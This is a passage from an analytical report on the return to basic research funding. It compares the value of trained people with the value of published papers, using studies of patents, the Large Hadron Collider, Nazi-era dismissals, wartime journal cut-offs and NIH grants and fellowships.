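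Arora and colleagues may have put some of the most useful papers in the wrong category. In one check, they broadened their measure of university inventions to include any outside paper that a patent had cited. More of these papers meant fewer company patents, just as more university patents did. One can read this as further evidence of competition, but it also means that the "abstract" knowledge the economists say has little effect is knowledge that nobody has yet turned into an invention. University patents are also codified knowledge, so the study contrasts knowledge that someone has developed for use with knowledge that nobody has, as much as it contrasts people with text.

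Timing also affects the comparison. The economists reduced the weight of a paper by 15 per cent a year, so it counted for about a fifth of its original weight after ten years and about 4 per cent after twenty. They then looked for a response in the following year. A graduate can start work within months, while a discovery may take decades to become useful. Martin and Tang warn that evaluating research too early favours the kinds that pay off quickly. Early evaluation also favours people over papers, for the same reason.

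The study also left out start-ups, since it sampled only companies listed on the stock market, most of them well established. When a university invention helps a new firm take customers from an old one, the old firm's loss appears in the data but the new firm's gain does not, although customers may be better off. The same happens when trained people start companies instead of joining existing ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that start-ups and other private companies capture much of the value of published knowledge, but they did not measure it.

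The final problem is that thousands of companies can use the same paper, whereas a graduate can work for only one employer at a time. Suppose a new method of chemical analysis made every company in the sample 1 per cent more inventive in 2005. Arora and colleagues would count none of this benefit, because they removed anything common to all companies in a given year. Their method detects papers' effects only when companies with more relevant papers do better than companies with fewer. These shared benefits can be large. *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* (Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, 2025) cites an economic model in which about 90 per cent of the benefits of companies' basic research go to someone other than the company that did it. A study that leaves out shared benefits is likely to undervalue papers more than people.

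### Adding up the benefits of a collider

Economists who study a single facility can count benefits to people other than company shareholders. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) is a cost-benefit analysis of the world's largest particle accelerator, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Physicists used the collider to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The collider is a hard case for economists because that discovery has no known practical use.

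The analysis covers 1993 to 2025. In simplified form, the formula is:

Net present value = Σ (S + T + H + C − costs) ÷ 1.03^t + E + Q

The symbol Σ means that one adds up the result for every year, and *t* is the number of years after 2013. Dividing by 1.03^t reduces the value of later benefits, so that €1,000 received ten years later counts as €744. The letters stand for the following:

- S is the value of publications to scientists.
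- T is the value of new technology and software to companies and other organisations.
- H is human capital, which here means the extra pay that students and young researchers earn because they trained at the collider.
- C is the cultural value to people who visit CERN or follow its news.
- E is what taxpayers would pay simply to know that the discoveries exist.
- Q is the value of any practical uses of the discoveries that nobody can now predict.

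Florio and colleagues estimated benefits of €16.4 billion and costs of €13.5 billion, for a net gain of €2.9 billion.

| Benefit | Value (€ billion) | Share of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Training (H) | 5.5 | 34% |
| Technology and software (T) | 5.3 | 32% |
| Knowing the discoveries exist (E) | 3.2 | 20% |
| Culture and outreach (C) | 2.1 | 13% |
| Publications (S) | 0.3 | 2% |
| Unpredictable uses of discoveries (Q) | Set to zero | 0% |

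Training came narrowly first, and publications were far behind every other item. Most of this result follows from how Florio and colleagues valued each item, so it is not strong evidence that people are the main product.

To value the training, Florio and colleagues estimated that about 36,800 students and postdoctoral researchers would train on the collider's projects. They asked 384 current and former trainees how much the experience had added, or would add, to their pay. Those who already had jobs put it at 9.3 per cent on average. Florio and colleagues added 2.5 percentage points because some trainees had moved to better-paid work outside research. They then applied the combined 11.8 per cent to typical American salaries over a 40-year career, which gave a total of €5.5 billion, or about €150,000 per person.

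This figure depends on what people believed about their own careers. Florio and colleagues acknowledged that ideally they would have compared former trainees with similar people who had trained elsewhere, but most trainees had arrived too recently. The selection problem from the previous section therefore applies in full. If the true effect on pay was below about 5.6 per cent, and every other figure stayed the same, the collider's costs would exceed its measured benefits. The figure also measures gains to the trainees themselves, which are a weaker reason for public funding than gains to other people.

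Florio and colleagues valued publications only by their usefulness to other scientists, not by their content. They assumed that each paper by the collider's own scientists was worth what it cost in salaries, so they left both the cost and the benefit out of the calculation. The 2 per cent therefore covers later papers by other physicists who cited that work, plus citations and downloads, and almost entirely excludes the value of the collider's own papers.

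Florio and colleagues also set the value of unpredictable uses, Q, to zero, which they regarded as cautious because it could only make the collider look worse. The assumption is reasonable for judging whether the collider was worth building, but it makes a comparison between people and papers one-sided, because it removes the largest possible benefit of publishing and leaves the benefits of training intact. They point out that Einstein's theories of relativity, published in 1905 and 1916, are now essential to satellite navigation, a use that an economist applying their method in 1920 would have valued at zero.

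Some codified knowledge also appears in other rows of the table. About 62 per cent of the technology benefit, or €3.3 billion, comes from software that CERN gives away. One of the two main programs helps analysts, many of them in finance, handle large amounts of data, and the other simulates how radiation passes through matter. Arguably, the discoveries that taxpayers would pay to know about are codified knowledge too, although the estimate of their value is rough because it comes from interviews with 1,027 university students in four countries. Regrouping the same figures to count these two items with publications gives €6.7 billion, or 41 per cent of the benefits, and moves codified knowledge from last place to first, ahead of training.

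Florio and colleagues wrote partly in answer to Martin and Tang, who had thought such a calculation impossible. They put defensible monetary values on several of the benefits by leaving out the one that Martin and Tang thought hardest to measure, so the objection still applies to comparisons between channels.

### The collider's upgrade

Engineers are upgrading the collider to produce many more particle collisions. *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a Big Science Center* (Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method to compare the upgrade with running the existing machine until 2031 and then stopping the experiments. This comparison is more useful to a funder because it estimates what the additional money would add.

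Training again came first, with 40.3 per cent of the additional benefits. Technology followed with 37.7 per cent, the value of knowing about discoveries with 10.7 per cent, and culture and publications with about 5.6 per cent each. Bastianin and colleagues estimated a 94 per cent chance that the upgraded programme's benefits would exceed its costs. They too left out the value of any future discovery, and Florio co-wrote both studies, so this is not independent support for placing a low value on papers.

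Regrouping the benefits gives a different result for the upgrade, where written knowledge accounts for about 25 per cent of the additional benefits, well below training. That share includes publications, the value of knowing about discoveries, and free software, which accounts for only 8.5 per cent. Without the upgrade, the experiments would end and there would be far fewer places for young researchers, whereas the software already exists. Even at one laboratory and with one method, the share that comes through people depends on whether one counts the whole project or only the next phase.

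### Surveys, patents and medical research

Other evidence points to a larger role for papers. In *Links and Impacts* (2002), Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh reported the results of the Carnegie Mellon survey, which asked managers of American industrial laboratories to rate the ways findings from public research had reached their recent projects. The managers rated published papers and reports above recently hired graduates, and also gave high ratings to conferences, informal conversations and consulting. Cohen was unlikely to overlook the importance of trained staff, since he had earlier developed the theory of absorptive capacity with Levinthal.

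This seems to contradict the older studies that put recruitment first, as well as the findings of Arora and colleagues. But the question about recent hires is narrow. It excludes a chemist who joined the company twelve years ago, even if everything that chemist does still depends on graduate training. And when a manager reports that a project relied on a journal article, the survey records the article as the source but not the person in the laboratory who had to find it, understand it and see how to use it.

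The evidence from patents is similar. Martin and Tang cite Francis Narin and colleagues (1997), who found that about three-quarters of the scientific papers cited in US industrial patents came from publicly funded science. Later studies reviewed by Arora and colleagues found that patents have come to cite papers more often over time, especially in the life sciences and among start-ups. This suggests that companies do use published research, and it is consistent with the idea that they need people who can read it. In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found that patents have become less likely to cite novel science as large companies have withdrawn from doing their own research. The papers were still available, but those companies probably had fewer scientists who could use them.

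The case for written knowledge is strongest in medicine. Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. According to Arora and colleagues, Azoulay's team found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies. More than half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the NIH had meant to study. Martin and Tang report Andrew Toole's (1999) estimate that a 1 per cent increase in the stock of public basic research eventually raised the number of new medical compounds on the market by 2.0 to 2.4 per cent.

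These results show that public money for medical research leads to private invention. They don't show that this happens through papers, because NIH grants also pay for students and postdoctoral researchers whom drug companies later hire. A drug company can often use a published finding, such as the discovery that a certain protein drives a disease, more directly than an aircraft maker can use a paper about the physics of metals. This is a plausible reason for the difference between industries, but neither estimate tests it.

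Shvadron offers better evidence that companies use published findings. He studied what happened after companies published their own papers. Outside scientists built on the work, and the companies then used the outsiders' results in new inventions. To check that this was not simply because better research attracts more attention, he used journals' nearly random assignment of papers to issues. More follow-up work by outsiders led companies to invest more in science and to patent more, particularly if they were technological leaders. The outside findings were very close to what these companies were already doing, and 25 broad subfields can't capture that kind of relevance.

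### Why the results differ

The studies look less contradictory once we separate how much companies depend on papers from how they respond to additional ones. A company may use the scientific literature every day and still not change its plans when the literature grows by a tenth, because its staff already have more than they can read. Graduates are scarcer, so when universities train more of them, the company can fill posts it could not fill before. Papers can therefore rank first among the things the Carnegie Mellon managers said their projects had depended on, and still rank last in the study by Arora and colleagues, which measured how companies responded to an increase in supply.

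People and papers also make each other more useful, so dividing the benefit between them is partly arbitrary. Suppose a company needs both a chemist and a published method to develop a new coating worth €1 million. If either is missing, the company gains nothing, so each is in one sense responsible for the whole million, and no calculation can establish that 60 per cent belongs to the chemist. Hsu, Hsu and Zhou (2016), in *Industry University Collaboration*, found that companies that collaborated more with universities produced more and better patents, and appeared to gain through both the knowledge they acquired and the people they recruited. A sharper test is to see what happens when one of the two suddenly disappears, as when war cut scientists off from foreign journals.

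Almost all of these studies support the most modest of the three claims from the beginning of the report, that trained people are one of several important benefits of basic research. The claim that they are the most valuable thing companies get from it has good support for large American companies over a few years, especially when considering what a further increase in research would bring. The support is weaker for drug companies, and the Carnegie Mellon managers might not have agreed with the claim.

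The evidence does not show that people account for most of the total return to society. Arora and colleagues measured only the gains of established companies. The collider studies count many more kinds of benefit, and in them training was the largest single item, at 34 and 40 per cent of the total. Those shares would shrink if any of the discoveries turned out to be useful, but nobody can yet say by how much.

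## What happens when people, or papers, are suddenly lost or gained?

Research grants pay for people and papers together, so economists who want to separate their effects look for natural experiments. These are events outside the researchers' control that change one factor for some people or places but not others.

Most upheavals change too many things at once to isolate the effect of losing people or papers. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. About 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing under a foreign affiliation, 22 per cent of the top universities had suffered physical damage, and collaboration with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40 per cent. Any of these changes could explain part of the decline. Cuts in research funding, such as the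 recent ones in the United States, also affect people and papers together.

Two older events come closer to removing only the people or only the papers. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from universities, but their published work remained. In 1914 the First World War cut scientists off from journals published in enemy countries.

### Students who lost their professors

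On 7 April 1933 the new German government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most university professors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, counted 41 dismissals among Germany's 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. Those dismissed were 18 per cent of the professors but had produced 47 per cent of the whole group's recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

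Waldinger studied how much the quality of professors matters to doctoral students. He scored each professor by the citations to their articles from 1925 to 1932, and used the average score as the department's quality. A department with scores of 1, 2 and 6 has a quality of 3, which falls to 1.5 if the best professor leaves. He followed all 690 people who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compared the change in students' results in departments whose quality fell with the change in departments that lost nobody. Because he compared changes, it does not matter that Göttingen had always attracted better students than most places.

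| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Wrote anything that others later cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

In every row the effect is a little more than half the average. Students could still read the dismissed professors' papers, but these evidently did not make up for losing the teachers.

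The main doubt is whether the students lost skills or something else. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated quickly and could not keep supervising, so some students had to change supervisors partway through a thesis. Students also lost well-known people who could have recommended them for jobs. The best mathematics students often moved to study under a leading professor, and they may have stopped going to Göttingen. This probably explains only part of the result, since even the students who finished in 1938 had on average entered university in 1930, before the dismissals. Waldinger also repeated the analysis without Jewish students, whom the government was persecuting, and found the same effects.

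All four outcomes concern academic success. About half of these students also qualified as schoolteachers, and fewer than one in five became full professors. If worse training made someone a worse teacher or a worse industrial mathematician, the study would not detect it.

### Colleagues and buildings

The professors who kept their jobs were much less affected than the students. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found that the quality of the local department had no effect on how much professors produced, but the quality of their co-authors had a large effect. He concluded that young researchers depend on their department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it.

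*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the dismissals with those of the bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. In the short run, losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. Only the reduction caused by losing scientists persisted in the long run.

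The likely reason is recruitment. According to a later paper that Waldinger co-wrote, departments that lost scientists went on to hire weaker ones, because leading scientists attract other good scientists. This makes lost scientists harder to replace than a laboratory, which a university can rebuild with money alone.

The two losses are not really the same size, however, because the dismissed mathematicians were much more productive than their colleagues. A department that lost 10 per cent of its people may have lost far more than 10 per cent of its ability. The study also compares people with buildings, so it gives a good reason to protect scientists before laboratories but does not test whether people matter more than papers.

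### Émigré chemists in the United States

Other countries gained some of the people Germany lost. Of the 93 chemistry professors dismissed from German and Austrian universities, 26 later worked in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) asked whether American inventors patented more as a result.

The US patent office sorts inventions into technology classes. German or Austrian academic chemists had patents in 166 of these classes. In 60 of them, at least one of the chemists was someone who emigrated to the United States, and the other 106 served as the comparison group. The table gives the average number of patents by American inventors per class per year, excluding the émigrés' own.

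| Technology classes | 1920–32 | 1933–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| With patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

Patenting therefore grew by about 108 more patents per class per year in the émigrés' fields. When the economists adjusted for differences between the classes, such as their age and how much foreigners patented in them, the estimate fell to 75 more patents, an increase of 31 per cent. The version published in 2014 gives the same percentage.

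The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to consider American conditions. This method gave an increase of 71 per cent. They think the simpler estimate may be too low because anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

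The estimates may also be too high. When the economists allowed each class to continue on its own pre-1933 trend, many of the yearly effects were no longer statistically significant. The effect also seems too large to credit to the professors alone. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 for every émigré professor, though this counts some patents more than once because a patent can be in several classes. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were the "tip of the iceberg" of a larger migration of chemists. If so, the 31 per cent measures the effect of many more than 26 people. It may also include some growth unrelated to migration.

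Almost all of the increase came from newcomers. After the dismissals, about 58 more American inventors per year entered each of the émigrés' classes than one would otherwise expect, and about 44 of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already active before 1933 did not benefit, and those who specialized in the émigrés' fields became very slightly less likely to patent. The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, which would make sense if the émigrés first had to train people.

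The patent records don't show who trained whom, though. A first-time patentee may be a new graduate or a fifty-year-old chemist, and most of the newcomers may never have met an émigré. The evidence is more direct for the 47 people who shared a patent with one. They had eight patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields. But the group includes only people who patented with an émigré, so its patent count was bound to rise.

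An influx of experts does not always help those already in a field. Moser and colleagues cite a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that established American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived in the 1990s. The two groups may have been competing for a fixed amount of journal space and other resources, a limit that chemists seeking patents did not face.

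### Scientists cut off from foreign journals

The First World War divided the scientific world into the Allies, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central Powers until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used this break to estimate how much scientists depend on research done elsewhere.

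The stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue show how long journals took to arrive. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the First World War and about 500 days in 1917. It still took about 150 days in 1919 and about 100 in the early 1920s. Harvard had one of the richest university libraries in the world, so other universities probably waited longer.

The share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the other side soon fell by about 85 per cent, relative to work from their own country. They went on citing the other side's pre-war papers as before, so they seem to have been unaware of the newer ones rather than ignoring them out of spite.

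Iaria and colleagues estimated the effect on research by comparing fields that had relied on different countries before the war. American biochemists had drawn heavily on the best research from the other side, while American biologists had relied more on American work. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Across all the countries and fields, scientists who had depended on the other side's best work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

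The effects also reached technology. Iaria and colleagues listed new words that scientists introduced in the titles of their papers and searched for them in more than 2.5 million American patents. "Magnetron", the name of a device that generates microwaves, appeared 9,638 times. Scientists who had lost access to the research they relied on introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents.

The war could also have reduced output by killing scientists or moving them into weapons research. Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research were not more likely to die than others. The results also held without chemists, who did the most weapons work, and after accounting for anything that affected a whole field on one side of the war in a given year.

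A more serious problem for comparing people with papers is that scientists lost personal contact as well as journals. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Germany sent 70 delegates to the main mathematics congress in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924. In the 1920s the journals were arriving a few months late, while the boycott kept German scientists out of at least half of international conferences until 1926. Some of the fall in output may therefore have been due to missed conversations, which are more like the contact that British laser builders needed than like reading. The study shows that outside knowledge matters a great deal, but it does not show how much of that knowledge came from print.

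### Cheap reprints and confiscated patents

During the Second World War, the US government allowed American publishers to reprint German-owned science books, and the reprints were much cheaper than the originals. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser (2021) compared these books with Swiss ones, which the programme did not cover because Switzerland was neutral. Scientists cited the reprinted books more, and the lower prices particularly helped those at less wealthy institutions.

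Publishers presumably reprinted the books they expected Americans to want, so some of the extra citations might have come anyway. A citation also shows only that someone used the book, not that the resulting research was good. Still, nobody moved to another country or gained a new supervisor because of the programme, so it isolates the effect of written knowledge better than the wartime break does.

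The other policy came after the First World War, when the government let American companies use German-owned chemical patents. Moser and colleagues cite Moser and Voena's earlier finding that American inventors then patented 20 per cent more in the affected categories. This is not far below the 31 per cent for the émigré chemists, but the categories were narrower and companies gained a legal right to use the inventions, not just a chance to read about them. According to Iaria and colleagues, the increase came in the 1930s, more than a decade after the war. A likely explanation is that American chemists had to learn how to make the products before they could improve on them.

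### Eminent scientists and ordinary trainees

These studies support the idea that people are important, but they mostly measure the loss or arrival of professors. The claim that trained people are the main product of basic research funding is mainly about ordinary graduates who leave for jobs in industry or government. None of the studies measures what employers lose when a group of these graduates is missing. Waldinger followed doctoral students, but he estimated the value of their teachers.

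The closest evidence comes from the younger chemists who left Germany. Moser and colleagues identified 62 who had not held faculty posts, 34 of whom moved to the United States. These junior émigrés took out 175 American patents between 1920 and 1970, compared with 157 for the émigré professors. This suggests that less eminent scientists can also contribute a great deal. But the names came from a biographical dictionary, which probably left out the unsuccessful. The junior émigrés also had longer careers ahead of them, since they were about 30 in 1933 and the professors were about 45.

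The studies also measure papers, citations and patents, which are at best rough signs of benefit to society. A hundred minor patents can be worth less than one new antibiotic. And when a chemist moves from Berlin to New York, Germany loses some of what America gains, so the increase in American patents is larger than the gain to the world as a whole.

### Substitutes or complements?

If people and papers were substitutes, a funder could make up for a shortage of one by paying for more of the other. If they are complements, each is worth more when there is more of the other. Two simple formulas show the difference:

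- *Substitutes:* output = skill + access to papers
- *Complements:* output = skill × access to papers

Suppose one chemist has a skill of 10 and another has a skill of 2, and a war reduces each one's access from 1 to 0.7. Under the first formula, both lose 0.3. Under the second, the better chemist loses 3 and the other loses 0.6.

Iaria and colleagues found that when the war cut scientists off, those of above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the others. The economists take this as a sign that skill and access are complements. The test is not perfect, because scientists who published almost nothing had little output to lose whether or not skill and access are complements.

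The dismissals also suggest that people in training need more than papers. German mathematics students had the literature but did worse without good teachers. American chemists could read German journals, which by 1927 were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, yet patenting seems to have increased when the German chemists themselves arrived. Established professors, however, could lose good local colleagues and still work as well as before. People seem to need other people most while they are learning. Once trained, they can learn much of what they need from papers and distant collaborators, so they have the most to lose if the papers stop coming.

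Training also depends on written knowledge. An earlier version of Biasi and Moser's study linked the cheap reprints to an increase in new PhDs as well as in citations. The reprints seem to have produced more trained people, so crediting those people's later work only to their training would miss part of the books' effect.

Papers look far more important in these studies than in the one by Arora and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the papers' quality. According to Iaria and colleagues, scientists who relied on the most-cited 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who relied on the top 3 per cent. If most of the value lies in a small number of papers, adding thousands of average ones may achieve little, while losing access to the best can do a lot of damage. Finding the best papers among millions is a skill, and Iaria and colleagues think it is now the hardest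 part of keeping up with research.

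## If people are the main product, should funders pay for training instead of research?

Even if trained people account for most of what society has gained from basic research, spending less on experiments and more on students makes sense only if the next pound spent on training would do as much good as earlier pounds did, and if a funder can pay for training without also paying for research.

### Average and marginal value

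Average value is total benefit divided by total spending. Marginal value is the benefit one more pound would add, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding how to spend new money.

Suppose a research council spends £10 million on a programme that trains 100 doctoral students. The benefits come to £30 million, of which £20 million comes through the students' later work and £10 million through papers. The council then receives another £1 million and has two options:

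- *Ten more students.* The laboratories are already crowded, so the newcomers get little supervision, and employers have already filled the jobs where such people are most useful. Each new student adds £80,000 of benefit, compared with £200,000 for each earlier one. The total is £0.8 million.
- *A better microscope that everyone shares.* It raises the value of the existing students' later work by 5 per cent, or £1 million, and the value of the papers by 8 per cent, or £0.8 million. The total is £1.8 million.

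The council should buy the microscope, even though two-thirds of the past benefit came through people. If the laboratories had empty benches and employers badly needed graduates, ten more students might be worth £3 million, in which case the council should pay for them instead. The two-thirds share is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to decide between the microscope and the students.

The estimates by Arora and colleagues are more useful to a funder than any share of past benefits, because they show how companies respond when the supply of graduates grows. They favour people over papers, but only for established companies and over a few years.

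### Can a funder buy training separately?

American funders pay for research training in several ways. A professor can use a research grant to hire students and postdoctoral researchers as assistants, a university can use a training grant to support a group of trainees, and a fellowship funds an individual student. Even trainees on fellowships and training grants usually work in laboratories that depend on research grants. Moving money from research grants to fellowships gives students more control over where they work, but they still need research to work on.

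The research council above illustrates the limits. Suppose each of its 100 students costs £50,000 in stipend and fees, leaving £50,000 per student for equipment, materials and supervision. If the council uses the same £10 million to train 150 students, only about £17,000 per student is left for research. With 200 students, nothing is left, so they would train as researchers without doing any research.

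Funders could pay for practice exercises instead of research, but students would probably learn less from them. In an exercise with a known answer, a student never has to decide whether an odd result is a mistake or a discovery, or whether to give up on an idea after a year. Supervisors also have more reason to pay attention when they want the project to succeed. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, advises people who mainly want to build a field to aim for good research.

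Waldinger's results support the same conclusion, since German doctoral students did worse when their departments lost leading researchers. The subject of the research may matter less, because Connor and colleagues found that employers saw little difference between recruits from "big" and "small" science.

In practice, training depends on research. The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) reports a survey of 50 graduate programme directors in which finding laboratories for new students was a major concern.

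### Evidence on fellowships

Two 2011 studies by the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren seem to favour paying for training. Both used NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* found that a postdoctoral fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20 per cent. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* found that a standard research grant (an R01), worth roughly $1.7 million, also led to about one additional publication, an increase of 7 per cent.

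A fellowship costs far less than $1.7 million, so it looks like a much cheaper way to get a paper. But Jacob and Lefgren suggested that the research grants had little effect because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. If so, the study shows only that one more grant makes little difference to an established scientist with other options, not what would happen if research money in general became scarce. Research grants also paid for many of the laboratories the fellows needed. And because both studies count papers, they are little help in judging the value of the people.

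A later study, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, examined the careers of people who applied for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1996 and 2008. Winning one raised the chance of later receiving an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of receiving an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. This is better evidence that fellowships develop researchers, but it counts only those who stay in NIH-funded research, so a fellow who leaves to develop vaccines at a drug company is counted the same as one who gives up science.

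Fellowships do not always help. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared young medical researchers in Russia who won a presidential grant with those whose applications failed, and found that the winners' articles and citations did not increase any more than the other group's. Adding similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small positive effect, but the author attributed it to talented young scientists becoming more productive as they matured, which would have happened without the grant.

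*Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (Richard Freeman, Tanwin Chang and Hanley Chiang, 2005) is one of the largest studies of funding for graduate students. It examined more than 200,000 applicants for the graduate fellowships of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of non-medical basic research. When the stipend was high relative to what other graduates earned, more people applied and the winners were academically stronger. Money can therefore draw able people towards research. The study does not show how much the fellowship improved the winners' later work, or what they would have done without it.

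### What happens when grants stop

Funding delays and cuts show how research grants support the people whose salaries they pay. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied R01 grants that the NIH renewed. An R01 lasts four or five years, and the money for a renewal sometimes arrives late. Between 2005 and 2018, more than one in five renewed grants had a funding gap of over 30 days.

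The economists linked university payrolls to tax records and compared staff in laboratories with and without a funding gap. In laboratories with a single R01, a gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to disappear from US employment records, an increase of almost 40 per cent. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers the increase was 6.1 percentage points, while professors' employment did not change. About 70 per cent of the effect on trainees came from people who were also missing from the 2020 census and so had probably left the country. Almost all the trainees who disappeared from the employment records published less afterwards.

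Staff in laboratories with several R01s were unaffected, which makes it more likely that the gap itself caused the departures. Gaps of more than 90 days had no greater effect than shorter ones. One scientist told the economists about a technician who had taken another job by the time the money arrived.

These results help explain why Jacob and Lefgren found that a research grant made so little difference. They counted the papers of the applicant, who usually has a secure job and can look for other funding. A postdoctoral researcher on the same grant may have to leave within weeks if the funding stops. A grant can therefore add little to a professor's papers and still matter a great deal to the people in the laboratory.

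Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied larger losses. Federal funding for a narrow field, such as research on heart disease, sometimes falls by at least 40 per cent in one year and later recovers. The cause is often an agency budget shortfall unrelated to the science. Using payroll and tax records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, the economists compared about 1,300 people who relied on a field that suffered such a cut with 16,700 who relied on fields that did not.

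The fields usually recovered within three years, but the individuals' own federal funding fell by about 28 per cent and stayed lower.

| Outcome for one person in one year | Average | Change after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Working at a brand-new high-tech company | 0.23% | −80% |
| Working at a university | 50% | −30% |
| Papers in biomedical journals | 0.30 | −15% |
| Being an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | Roughly doubled |

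The effect on start-ups was strongest among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, so research grants seem to help junior people take what they know into new companies. But at an average of 0.23 per cent, only about three of the 1,300 people would do this each year. Given the margin of error, the true fall could also be as small as 13 per cent.

The lost papers tended to be the more basic and more cited ones, while the additional patents were less cited than usual and more often belonged to companies. Private funding had replaced part of the federal money, so researchers' total funding fell by only 14 per cent. Babina and colleagues think the change in who paid probably mattered more than the change in the amount. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, while companies write contracts that give themselves broad rights over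 the results. A student might learn the same techniques with either kind of funding but have less freedom to use the results elsewhere if a company paid.

Neither study shows how a funder should divide a budget between training and research, because funding for both fell at the same time. Both studies do show that research grants are already, to a large extent, a way of paying for trainees.

### Wages and the supply of scientists

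Economists have another argument for spending on training that does not depend on how much past benefit came through people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that the number of scientists does not rise much when the government spends more on R&D. Salaries make up most R&D spending, so much of the extra money goes into higher pay.

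Suppose a country has 1,000 physicists who each cost £60,000 a year, and total spending on them rises by 10 per cent. If nobody can train or recruit more physicists quickly, employers bid against one another until each costs £66,000. The country then spends £6 million more a year on the same amount of research by the same 1,000 people.

Using American wage data, Goolsbee found that government R&D spending raised scientists' pay, especially in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Economists who ignore this wage increase might overestimate the effectiveness of R&D spending by 30 to 50 per cent. Companies without government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford fewer scientists. Public research can therefore draw scientists away from private research, even if the public research is worthwhile.

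Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that the American government had made a similar mistake by subsidizing companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train more of them. Romer thought the way universities were organized limited their response, and considered programmes to increase the supply directly. One was a new kind of fellowship that students could take to the university of their choice, which would give universities a reason to compete for students.

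The studies by Shvadron and by Arora and colleagues give Romer's view some support. Most government money for dissertations supported training that would not have happened otherwise, and companies patented more when the supply of graduates grew. But a doctorate takes five or six years, so training cannot relieve a shortage quickly. Goolsbee's objection applies mainly to sudden increases in research spending and is weaker for gradual ones that give universities time to respond.

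However, funding more training tends to lower scientists' pay by increasing their supply. Hill's *Leave science careers to the market?* discusses a *Nature* article in which the journalist Colin Macilwain argued that governments should stop promoting science careers in schools, because these campaigns inflate the supply of scientists and let employers pay them less. Research funding tends to have the opposite effect on pay, as Goolsbee argued.

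Lower pay lets employers hire more scientists for the same money, so it is not necessarily a loss to society. But society does lose if lower pay leads the ablest students to choose finance or medicine instead, and the response to NSF stipends suggests that many would. A funder that pays for much more training without any increase in research jobs may therefore get more graduates but weaker ones.

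### Do universities train too many researchers?

Critics of doctoral education have long complained that universities train far more researchers than there are academic posts. If the number of professorships stays the same and each professor trains ten people over a career, only one of the ten can succeed them. According to *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (2026), from the NSF's statistics centre, NCSES, American universities awarded 58,131 doctorates in 2024, and the number has grown by an average of 3 per cent a year since 1958.

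The usual reply is that graduates who leave academia are the benefit of research training. If its value lies in what people do for companies, hospitals and governments, these graduates spread that value, and a system in which everyone became a professor would spread very little of it. Career records show that many graduates find technical jobs outside academia, and NCSES describes the job prospects of new science and engineering doctorates as generally robust.

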